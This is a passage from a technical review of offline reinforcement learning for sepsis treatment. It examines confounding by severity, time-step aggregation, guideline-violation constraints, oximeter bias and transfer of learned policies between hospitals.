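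The full model also scored higher than clinicians on the other two databases, by 0.634 to 0.521 on MIMIC-IV and by 0.604 to 0.534 on eICU, which has no notes in this study. In five further tests on eICU, Liang and colleagues trained on 146 hospitals and tested on 62 others, with an average value of 0.600. A policy trained on MIMIC-III and applied to eICU without retraining scored 0.562. Its advantage over clinicians was less than half that of the full model on eICU, which fits the concern that measurement habits differ between hospitals.

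The value estimates may be off by almost as much as the learned policy's advantage over clinicians, which is 0.151. With 13.2 percent mortality, rewards of +1 and −1, and stays of about twelve steps, the average discounted return in the MIMIC-III records should be about 0.66. FQE estimates 0.528 for clinicians, an error of about 0.13. The error is larger if the reward counts only deaths within the first 72 hours.

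The advantage over clinicians was greatest in the sickest patients, at 0.152 compared with 0.082 in those with low SOFA scores. Liang and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that measurement patterns are most informative in severe illness. However, MedDreamer, a competing method that plans with a learned model of the patient, also had a larger advantage in the sickest patients (0.104 compared with 0.045 in those with low scores). There may simply be more room to improve on clinicians' treatment of the sickest patients.

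### What the lower violation rate supports

The richer state also lowered the rate of guideline violations, with and without a limit. Because the check used recorded data in both cases, the comparison supports only the claim that a policy with more information about the patient chose fewer actions that the program counted as violations.

A drop in counted violations may not mean that real violations fell. In the example with 1,000 decisions, the drop from 85 to 60 could consist entirely of false alarms, which would leave the true number at 60. Liang and colleagues don't explain how their rules treat missing inputs. Their 16 measured variables and three fixed patient features (age, sex and a score for chronic illness) don't include body weight or total fluid, so a check for adequate fluid in mL/kg would need other data.

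The missingness features could make some violations harder to find because they help the policy recognise patients whose measurements are incomplete. If the program counts a missing input as compliance, training with a violation penalty could favour breaking rules in exactly those patients. The study contains no evidence that this happened, but its published violation rates could not show it. Comparing the rates for patients with complete and incomplete inputs would be a simple test.

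### What a four-hour row hides

Complete data can still be misleading when a program compresses four hours into one row. Suppose the half-hourly MAP readings are 72, 70, 50, 52, 70, 74, 74 and 74. Their average is 67, so a rule for MAP below 55 never applies, although the patient had two dangerously low readings in a row. Using the lowest value would show the drop, but it would also make the patient look untreated two hours after the pressure recovered. The row should contain both the lowest and the latest value.

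The order of treatments within a time step can also be lost. If one patient gets 2,400 mL of fluid and then norepinephrine, and another gets norepinephrine first and then the same amount of fluid, both rows contain 2,400 mL and norepinephrine. If the rule counts only fluid from earlier steps, both patients' treatment breaks it, and if it includes fluid from the current step, neither does. The 3-hour fluid rule has a similar problem, because a four-hour total doesn't show how much of the fluid was given in the first three hours.

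Late charting can reverse the recorded order of treatments. Suppose a bag of fluid finishes at 7:30, norepinephrine starts at 7:45, and the nurse enters the fluid at 8:10. If a new step begins at 8:00, the record shows norepinephrine in one step and the fluid in the next.

Researchers often pair each treatment with the observations from the previous time step to avoid using measurements that the treatment has already affected. This can also reverse cause and effect. Suppose MAP falls at 9:00 and a clinician starts norepinephrine at 9:14. With four-hour steps starting at 4:00 and 8:00, the program pairs the drug with the normal pressure from before 8:00. The fall then appears in the next state, as if norepinephrine had caused it. If steps start at random times, two events 14 minutes apart occur in the same one-hour step 77 percent of the time and in the same four-hour step 94 percent of the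 time.

More records of the same kind may not solve this. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, analyse a single decision where the data merge different patient histories into one record. They prove that the data are guaranteed to determine a policy's value only if the ratio of the policy's treatment probability to the clinicians' is the same for every merged history. Suppose two patients both have an average MAP of 67, but only one had a brief fall. Clinicians give a vasopressor with probability 0.9 after a fall and 0.1 otherwise, while a policy that uses only the average gives it with probability 0.5 to both. The ratios are 0.56 and 5, so even unlimited data in this form may not determine the policy's value.

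### A simulated trial of time steps

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured these effects in 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on continuous insulin infusions, where glucose readings and dose changes have precise times. In 39,342 cases, a clinician raised the dose after a high glucose reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes. Grouping the data into fixed time steps reversed the apparent order in more than 70 percent of the paired readings and dose changes, and longer steps reversed more. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose.

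Researchers can't measure how much this harms a policy from real records, so Frost and colleagues tested it in a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for some animal studies. They used 30 virtual patients, 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for testing. The simulator advances in 10-minute steps, and each insulin rate lasted for a random period of 10 minutes to 2 hours. A moderately skilled program acted as the clinician and generated 10 million transitions.

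Frost and colleagues trained three offline methods on four versions of the same data: the original decision times, a decision every 10 minutes, 2-hour averages and 4-hour averages. They repeated each experiment 50 times. IQL and conservative Q-learning clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on the original times. With 4-hour averages, all three methods did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60 percent worse than they did with the original times.

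Retrospective evaluation didn't detect the harm from averaging. On the averaged data, fitted Q evaluation (FQE) predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved in the simulator. On the data with original times, its predictions for IQL and conservative Q-learning were fairly accurate. A cost critic trained on averaged rows can learn the same false links, but the trial had no guideline rules, so it doesn't show how large the critic's error would be.

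The size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis. Glucose control depends on fewer variables, and the simulated decision times were random, whereas clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse. Frost and colleagues acknowledge both limits. But regrouping data into regular time steps, the practice they tested, is common. Of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 43 had done it.

### Step lengths in sepsis records

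Sun and Tang compared four step lengths on 18,377 MIMIC-III stays with 5.9 percent mortality. They scaled the fluid levels to the step length and tested every policy on data at all four lengths. Survival earned 100 points and death none, so a policy's estimated value is a survival percentage. The clinicians' value was 94.1. The table shows the weighted importance sampling results for the more stable of two training methods, with 95 percent intervals and effective sample sizes (ESS).

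| Policy's time step | Tested on 1-hour data | ESS | Tested on 4-hour data | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that time steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. Their evidence for better survival is weak, because the intervals around the estimates overlap widely and the 4-hour policy has the highest estimate, though with a low effective sample size (ESS). Liang and colleagues found that four-hour steps did slightly better, with 0.679 against 0.673 for two hours and 0.661 for one.

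Neither comparison contradicts the insulin trial, because both estimated survival from data already grouped into time steps. In the simulator, that kind of evaluation failed to reveal the damage. Neither study measured how step length affects guideline violations.

Shorter steps, however, mean more decisions per stay, and for most policies in the table the ESS on 1-hour data is about a third of that on 4-hour data. An alternative is to keep the original decision times and discount each reward by the number of hours that have passed. Liang and colleagues tried a version of this, and it raised their full model's value from 0.679 to 0.689.

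The guideline check doesn't have to use the same time step as the policy. Even if the policy makes a decision only every four hours, a program can read the original time stamps to find the lowest recent blood pressure and the fluid given before each vasopressor. This corrects the treatment history that the rules depend on, if staff entered the right times. It can't determine the order of treatments the policy recommends, because an action that combines fluid and a vasopressor for the next four hours doesn't specify which comes first. Checking a rule about that order would require actions with shorter steps or an explicit sequence.

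## When the records reflect biased or narrow practice

Complete and correctly timed records can still mislead a learning algorithm, because clinicians chose which patients received each treatment. They gave sicker patients more treatment and rarely tried some options. A limit on guideline violations has some of the same problems, and it can introduce others when the measurements it relies on are less accurate for some patients than for others.

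### Why treatment looks harmful

In the earlier example, a vasopressor with no effect looked harmful because severity was unrecorded. This is confounding by severity, which occurs because sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often. The same bias can hide a real benefit. Suppose a learner places 1,000 patients in the same state, although 800 are mildly ill and 200 severely ill. Norepinephrine makes no difference to the mildly ill and raises survival among the severely ill from 50 to 65 percent.

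| | Norepinephrine | No norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 76 of 80 survive (95%) | 684 of 720 survive (95%) |
| Severely ill | 104 of 160 survive (65%) | 20 of 40 survive (50%) |
| All patients in the state | 180 of 240 survive (75%) | 704 of 760 survive (93%) |

The learner has only the last row, so it withholds the drug from everyone and predicts 93 percent survival, but actual survival would be 86 percent. Clinicians achieved 88 percent, and giving the drug to every severely ill patient would achieve 89 percent.

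### How Liu and colleagues reduced the bias

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found this bias in policies trained on 21,189 MIMIC-III stays. Like the AI Clinician, their system groups patients into a fixed number of states (200 in this study). When a state mixed patients with and without septic shock, clinicians gave the two groups clearly different vasopressor doses, but the learner treated the patients as identical. The resulting policies favoured too little fluid and vasopressor.

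To address this, Liu and colleagues changed how the program groups patients. Ordinary clustering gives every measurement the same weight, so an unimportant difference between two patients counts as much as an important one. They first used canonical correlation analysis to find weighted combinations of the measurements and the previous 12 hours of treatment that correlate most strongly with the dose given, the patient's sepsis or shock label, and death. They then clustered patients on the five strongest combinations to form states. In the 15 states with the most septic shock, clinicians' typical doses for patients with and without shock were much closer together than before.

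That check is not fully independent, because the method had already used doses and shock labels to choose its weights. The study also counts a patient as in shock only if they received a vasopressor. Similar doses within a state therefore don't prove that the patients were equally ill.

Another result suggests that some bias remained. Liu and colleagues evaluated a policy that gives patients no vasopressors and at most 100 mL of fluid every four hours. Even with the improved states, the policy's estimated value did not differ significantly from that of clinicians' treatment. Withholding treatment may not have harmed the patients who began their stay without sepsis, but it would almost certainly have harmed those in shock.

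Sorting most patients correctly by severity may not be enough to correct a treatment ranking. In the 1,000-patient example, suppose better measurements let the learner sort 90 percent of each group correctly. The state meant for severe illness then contains 180 severely ill patients and 80 mildly ill ones. Survival in that state is 67 percent with norepinephrine and 80 percent without it, so the learner still withholds the drug. It ranks the treatments correctly only when it sorts more than 97 percent of patients correctly.

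The system also estimates its uncertainty by retraining on 100 bootstrap samples. It rejected 69.9 percent of clinicians' decisions as worse than its recommendation, with 99 percent confidence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that bootstrapping can't detect bias in the data, and that a clinician with better information may get better outcomes than a policy with a higher estimated value.

Researchers have since tried other ways to reduce the bias. Liang and colleagues added clinical notes and measurement patterns to the patient state, which gives the learner more of the information clinicians acted on. The 2026 stroke study *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* instead adjusted the reward for differences between patients. Both approaches still depend on someone having recorded the signs of severity.

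### What a written rule can correct

Suppose 60 of the 200 severely ill patients have such low blood pressure that a guideline rule requires a vasopressor. The rule doesn't depend on outcomes in the records, so confounding can't weaken it. If the program enforces the rule, those 60 patients get norepinephrine, and nine more of them survive than would have without it. The other 140 severely ill patients meet no rule, so the policy still withholds the drug from them, and 21 more of them die than if they had received it.

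Even for the 60 patients, the rule excludes only one option. The policy still ranks the permitted doses by their outcomes in the records, and clinicians gave higher doses to sicker patients, so the lowest permitted dose tends to look best. A patient who needs 0.27 µg/kg/min might get 0.04 without the program counting a violation. A stricter rule could set a minimum dose, but the right dose depends on how the patient's blood pressure responds.

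A limit that permits some violations corrects less than a hard rule does. The learner uses the permitted violations where breaking the rule appears to help most, and confounding can make useless violations look very beneficial. With rewards of +1 and −1, withholding norepinephrine in the example appears to gain 0.35 per patient. The policy would comply only once the multiplier exceeded 0.35, and by then it would also have given up any justified exception with a real benefit of 0.10.

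Rules against overtreatment, such as the two examples from Liang and colleagues, push a policy toward less treatment, as does confounding by severity. A rule set for sepsis therefore needs rules against undertreatment as well.

### Keeping states and actions within the data

A different constraint keeps the policy within data support, where the records contain enough similar cases. Penalising actions that are rare in the records isn't enough, because common actions can add up to a rare state. For example, many patients receive 500 mL of fluid in a four-hour step, but a policy that repeats this dose for 18 steps gives nine litres.

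At the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Yan and colleagues presented Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning (OGSRL), which restricts states and actions together. Its "guardian" estimates how densely recorded decisions surround each combination of state and dose. The designer decides what small share of recorded decisions to treat as outliers, and that share determines the density threshold. Each decision below the threshold counts as 1, and the policy has to keep the discounted sum under a limit.

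Two further limits on the patient's condition are that oxygen saturation should be at least 92 percent and urine output at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, which is 160 mL per four-hour step for an 80 kg patient. The policy chooses only fluid and vasopressor doses and doesn't control the oxygen supply or the ventilator, so it can affect oxygen saturation only indirectly, for instance by avoiding fluid overload in the lungs.

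Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 MIMIC-III stays. The patient state has 13 features, most of them chosen for their correlation with the SOFA score. They include bilirubin, urine output and several measures of breathing, but not blood pressure or lactate. Omitting blood pressure is a serious gap in a policy that doses vasopressors, because clinicians set those doses largely by blood pressure. Without blood pressure, the learner can't separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the low pressure that prompted its use. A program also can't check a rule about MAP from this state.

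The reward at each step is 1 divided by the SOFA score. An improvement from 2 to 1 therefore adds 0.5, while an improvement from 10 to 9 adds only 0.011. The reward favours improvements in patients who are nearly well over equal improvements in the sickest.

The researchers built a simulator from the records. Given a state and a dose, it predicts the next state from similar recorded cases. They trained the policy in this simulator with constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, each estimated to keep the policy within its limits. For comparison, they trained policies with TRPO, which ignores the two limits on the patient's condition, and with conservative Q-learning, which learns directly from the records.

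| Method | Decisions matching clinicians' | More treatment when a reading was too low | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 13.0% | 4.86% |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 90.9% | 30.5% | 5.53% |
| TRPO | 0.004% | 2.5% | not available |
| TRPO with guardian | 57.1% | 36.9% | 2.32% |
| CPO | 0.004% | 49.6% | not available |
| CPO with guardian (OGSRL) | 54.9% | 44.8% | 1.38% |
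| Standard care | – | – | 6.32% |

Without the guardian, training in the simulator failed. The CPO policy changed its fluid dose by an average of 49,200 from one step to the next, which would be 49 litres if the unit is millilitres. With the guardian, the average change was 647, almost the same as the clinicians' 648. But a cap on the dose would also have prevented changes that large, so the comparison doesn't show how much the guardian adds to a system with ordinary dose limits.

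With the guardian, conservative Q-learning matched clinicians more often, but its estimated mortality rose from 4.86 to 5.53 percent. Yan and colleagues' table therefore contradicts their conclusion that guarded methods outperform unguarded ones on all measures. The table's third column is also hard to interpret, because extra fluid can worsen low oxygen saturation.

Compared with standard care, OGSRL had 49.8 percent fewer states with low oxygen saturation and 19.6 percent fewer with low urine output. TRPO with the guardian reduced low urine output by 19.0 percent without an explicit limit on it, so OGSRL's limit seems to have added little. Because these figures are relative to standard care, they don't show whether the policy met its limits.

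### Why 1.38 percent is a model's estimate

The 1.38 percent mortality estimate comes from a simulation, and no patient received treatment from this policy. The program took real patients from the test set, used the policy to set their doses in the nearest-neighbour simulator, and calculated the share who entered a "dead" state before the simulation ended.

The policy also learned from the same kind of simulator, so training and evaluation share its errors. One likely error is confounding by severity. If, among patients with similar recorded features, clinicians gave less vasopressor to those with higher blood pressure, the simulator will predict good outcomes after low doses even for patients whose pressure is low.

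The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. A fall in mortality from 6.32 to 1.38 percent would mean that changing fluid and vasopressor doses alone prevents one death for every 20 patients. But the CLOVERS trial found no difference in mortality between early and delayed vasopressors.

The guardian doesn't remove confounding either. In the 1,000-patient example, clinicians gave no norepinephrine to 760 patients. Withholding it is therefore well represented in the data, so the guardian would accept a policy that withholds it from everyone.

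### The assumptions behind the safety theorem

Yan and colleagues prove that a policy trained with slightly stricter limits will, with high probability, meet the original limits in reality and achieve close to the best possible reward. "Safe" here means only that the average discounted costs stay below their limits. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The next state depends only on the recorded state and the dose. Hidden severity would break this assumption.
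- Every supported combination of state and dose has at least some minimum density in the records. Yan and colleagues call this a strong assumption in general but consider it reasonable for offline learning.
- The densities change smoothly, so similar patients respond similarly.
- A program can calculate the costs exactly from the state. A second version of the theorem relaxes this.
- The dataset is large enough for an accurate model of how patients respond.

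The last assumption is very demanding. One term in the error bound is proportional to

√(log(1/δ) / (N × h²ⁿ⁺ᵐ)),

where N is the number of recorded transitions, h is the width over which the model smooths the data, and δ is an allowed probability of failure. The state has n = 13 features and the action has m = 2, so the exponent of h is 28. With h = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 80 billion transitions. The dataset has fewer than 400,000. A larger h needs less data but averages over less similar patients, which increases another term in the bound.

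The theorem about data support also states a stronger guarantee than its proof derives. It gives the failure probability as exp(−2N²(α_c − α)), where N is the number of data points and α_c − α is the gap between two outlier rates, but the proof derives exp(−2N(α_c − α)²). With a gap of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the stated version requires six data points and the derived version about 600. Both versions assume that the data points are independent, but decisions for the same patient are not. The mathematics helps justify the design, but it doesn't certify the policy trained on these records.

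### Constraints inferred from what clinicians avoid

A designer can also infer the violation cost from the records. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning does this by assuming that clinicians pursue the same reward as the learner but obey unwritten limits. If a policy that optimizes only reward often takes an action that clinicians avoid, the method treats the action as breaking one of these limits.

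Such methods usually train a network to score how permissible each decision is, from 0 to 1. Training raises the score for clinicians' decisions and lowers it for the policy's. The cost of a decision is 1 minus its score. They then retrain the policy under a limit on this cost, and repeat both steps until its decisions resemble the clinicians' more closely.

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* adapts this idea to hospital records with a system called the Constraint Transformer. The network scores each decision using earlier observations and treatments, so it can detect abrupt dose changes as well as excessive doses. Because records contain few examples of unsafe treatment, a generative model produces artificial ones for comparison. In tests on medical tasks that included sepsis, the resulting policies produced unsafe actions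 less often and had lower estimated mortality, though the mortality estimate again comes from records, not a trial.

An inferred cost can capture knowledge that guidelines leave out, such as exceptions to the fluid rule. If clinicians consistently give less fluid to patients with a certain combination of heart and kidney disease, the network can learn that exception without anyone specifying it.

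The weakness is that the paper assumes clinicians' decisions are optimal. In Festor and colleagues' data, clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. If a reward-seeking policy left it untreated at the same rate, training would raise and lower the score for that decision equally often, so the method would be unlikely to label it unsafe. Conversely, if clinicians avoid a treatment because of local custom, cost or a drug shortage, the method may label it dangerous.

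The table shows how each type of constraint would treat the same decisions.

| Decision | Written rule | Data-support limit | Inferred constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a MAP of 50 untreated, as clinicians often did | forbids it, if a rule covers it | allows it | probably allows it |
| Giving 20 litres of fluid in four hours | forbids it only if a rule sets a cap | forbids it | probably forbids it |
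| Following new advice that clinicians had rarely tried | allows it | may forbid it | may forbid it |
| Withholding a useful drug from a patient whom no rule covers | allows it | allows it | probably allows it |

The third row matters for MIMIC-III, whose records end in 2012. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may prevent the discovery of treatments beyond observed practice. It may also prevent a policy from following newer guidelines. If a written rule requires a dose outside data support, no policy can satisfy both the rule and the data-support limit in that state. The search for conflicts between rules, described earlier, should therefore include that limit.

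Inferred constraints are more useful as suggestions than as a replacement for written rules. Clinicians can review the decisions the network scores as least permissible, then keep the constraints that have a medical reason and discard those that reflect custom. Common violations need written rules because neither of the other methods is likely to detect them.

### When the safety measurement is biased

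A written threshold is unfair when the measurement it uses is less accurate for some groups of patients. Most oxygen saturation readings come from a pulse oximeter, a sensor that shines light through the skin, usually at a fingertip. The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines warn that these devices are less accurate in people with darker skin and in patients with shock. If the device reads 94 percent when the true saturation is 89 percent, the patient is below the limit of 92 percent but no violation is recorded.

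Suppose the records contain 1,000 decisions for patients with lighter skin and 1,000 for patients with darker skin, and the true oxygen saturation is below 92 percent in 100 decisions in each group. The oximeter detects 90 of these cases in patients with lighter skin and 70 in patients with darker skin. If there are no false alarms, the measured violation rates are 9 and 7 percent, so the group with more undetected low oxygen appears safer. Limiting the measured rate to 8 percent in each group would make this worse, because the learner would improve care only for patients with lighter skin.

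OGSRL's reported reduction in low saturation has the same weakness, because the simulator predicts oximeter readings, not the true oxygen level. The 88 percent threshold that Wang and colleagues use in their simulators has it too. Arterial blood tests measure saturation more directly, but clinicians order them less often and mainly for sicker patients. A designer can use these tests to estimate the oximeter's error in each group if the analysis accounts for who was tested. This correction would be rough, because many records contain ethnicity but not skin colour.

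### Violations concentrated in one group

Even with accurate measurements, an average can hide a badly treated group, as in the earlier example of patients with heart failure. If a policy breaks the rules in 3 percent of decisions for 90 percent of patients and in 30 percent for the other 10 percent, the overall rate is

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.7%,

assuming equally long stays. This is well below a 10 percent limit, although the smaller group has more than half of all violations. Its rate could rise to 73 percent before the policy exceeded the limit. To guarantee a rate of at most 10 percent in that group through the overall limit alone, the designer would have to set κ at 1 percent.

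Giving each group its own limit and multiplier is more direct. The groups should be based on patient characteristics for which the rules or the data might fail, such as age, heart failure, kidney disease, skin colour or ethnicity. A higher violation rate in one group isn't always a fault. For example, patients with heart failure may have more justified exceptions to a fluid rule, so clinicians need to review a sample of the violations before that group's limit is tightened.

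Setting a limit for each group requires much more data, because the safety margin described earlier widens as the sample shrinks. To meet a 10 percent limit with 2,000 independent decisions, the estimated rate must be no higher than about 9 percent. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients has only 200 decisions, so its estimate must be no higher than about 7 percent. With 50 decisions, the maximum is about 5 percent. The smallest groups therefore face the strictest training limits, which rule out more of their justified exceptions.

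Combining characteristics quickly leaves little data in each group. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 groups, with an average of about 62 decisions each from a test set of 2,000. If the true rate in every group were just above the limit, one or two groups would still pass a 95 percent test by chance. Importance weighting reduces the effective sample sizes further. A more realistic approach is to set limits for a few groups chosen in advance and report the rates for the others with their uncertainty.

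### Moving the policy to another hospital

The same policy can meet the violation limit at one hospital and exceed it at another because the mix of patient groups differs. Suppose the group with a 30 percent violation rate makes up 40 percent of patients at a second hospital. The overall rate there is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 30 = 13.8 percent, above the 10 percent limit. The multiplier can't correct this because training has ended. If the policy had met the limit in each group separately, it would also meet it for any mix of those groups, as long as the rates within the groups stayed the same.

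Those rates can also change at a second hospital, which may have different oximeters, record fluids differently, or admit patients to intensive care later in their illness. Yan and colleagues list their reliance on a single hospital system as a limitation, since its treatment patterns may not apply elsewhere. Their guardian works only during training, so at a new hospital it would not warn anyone that a patient is unlike those in the Boston records. A hospital could run the density check on each new patient and withhold the recommendation when support is too low. Refitting the guardian to local records would reduce warnings, but the guardian would then treat any common local mistake as familiar practice.

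Confounding can differ between hospitals even if the drug works identically. If a second hospital treated the same 1,000 patients described at the start of this section, but gave norepinephrine to a random half of each severity group, survival would be 89 percent with the drug and 86 percent without it. In the first hospital's records, the figures were 75 and 93 percent. Although the patients and the drug are the same, a learner would recommend treatment if trained on the second hospital's records and advise against it if trained on the first's.

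If policies learned separately at several hospitals rank the same doses differently, researchers should check whether the hospitals select patients for treatment differently before combining the records. Pooling these two hospitals in equal numbers would still make the drug look worse, with survival of 84 percent against 90 percent.

The written rules are the easiest part to transfer, although the hospital still has to map its own units, drug names and time stamps to the rule inputs. It can then calculate the recorded-state violation rate for each patient group before any clinician sees a recommendation. This check can show a rise in violations, but not whether the policy still ranks the permitted doses correctly.
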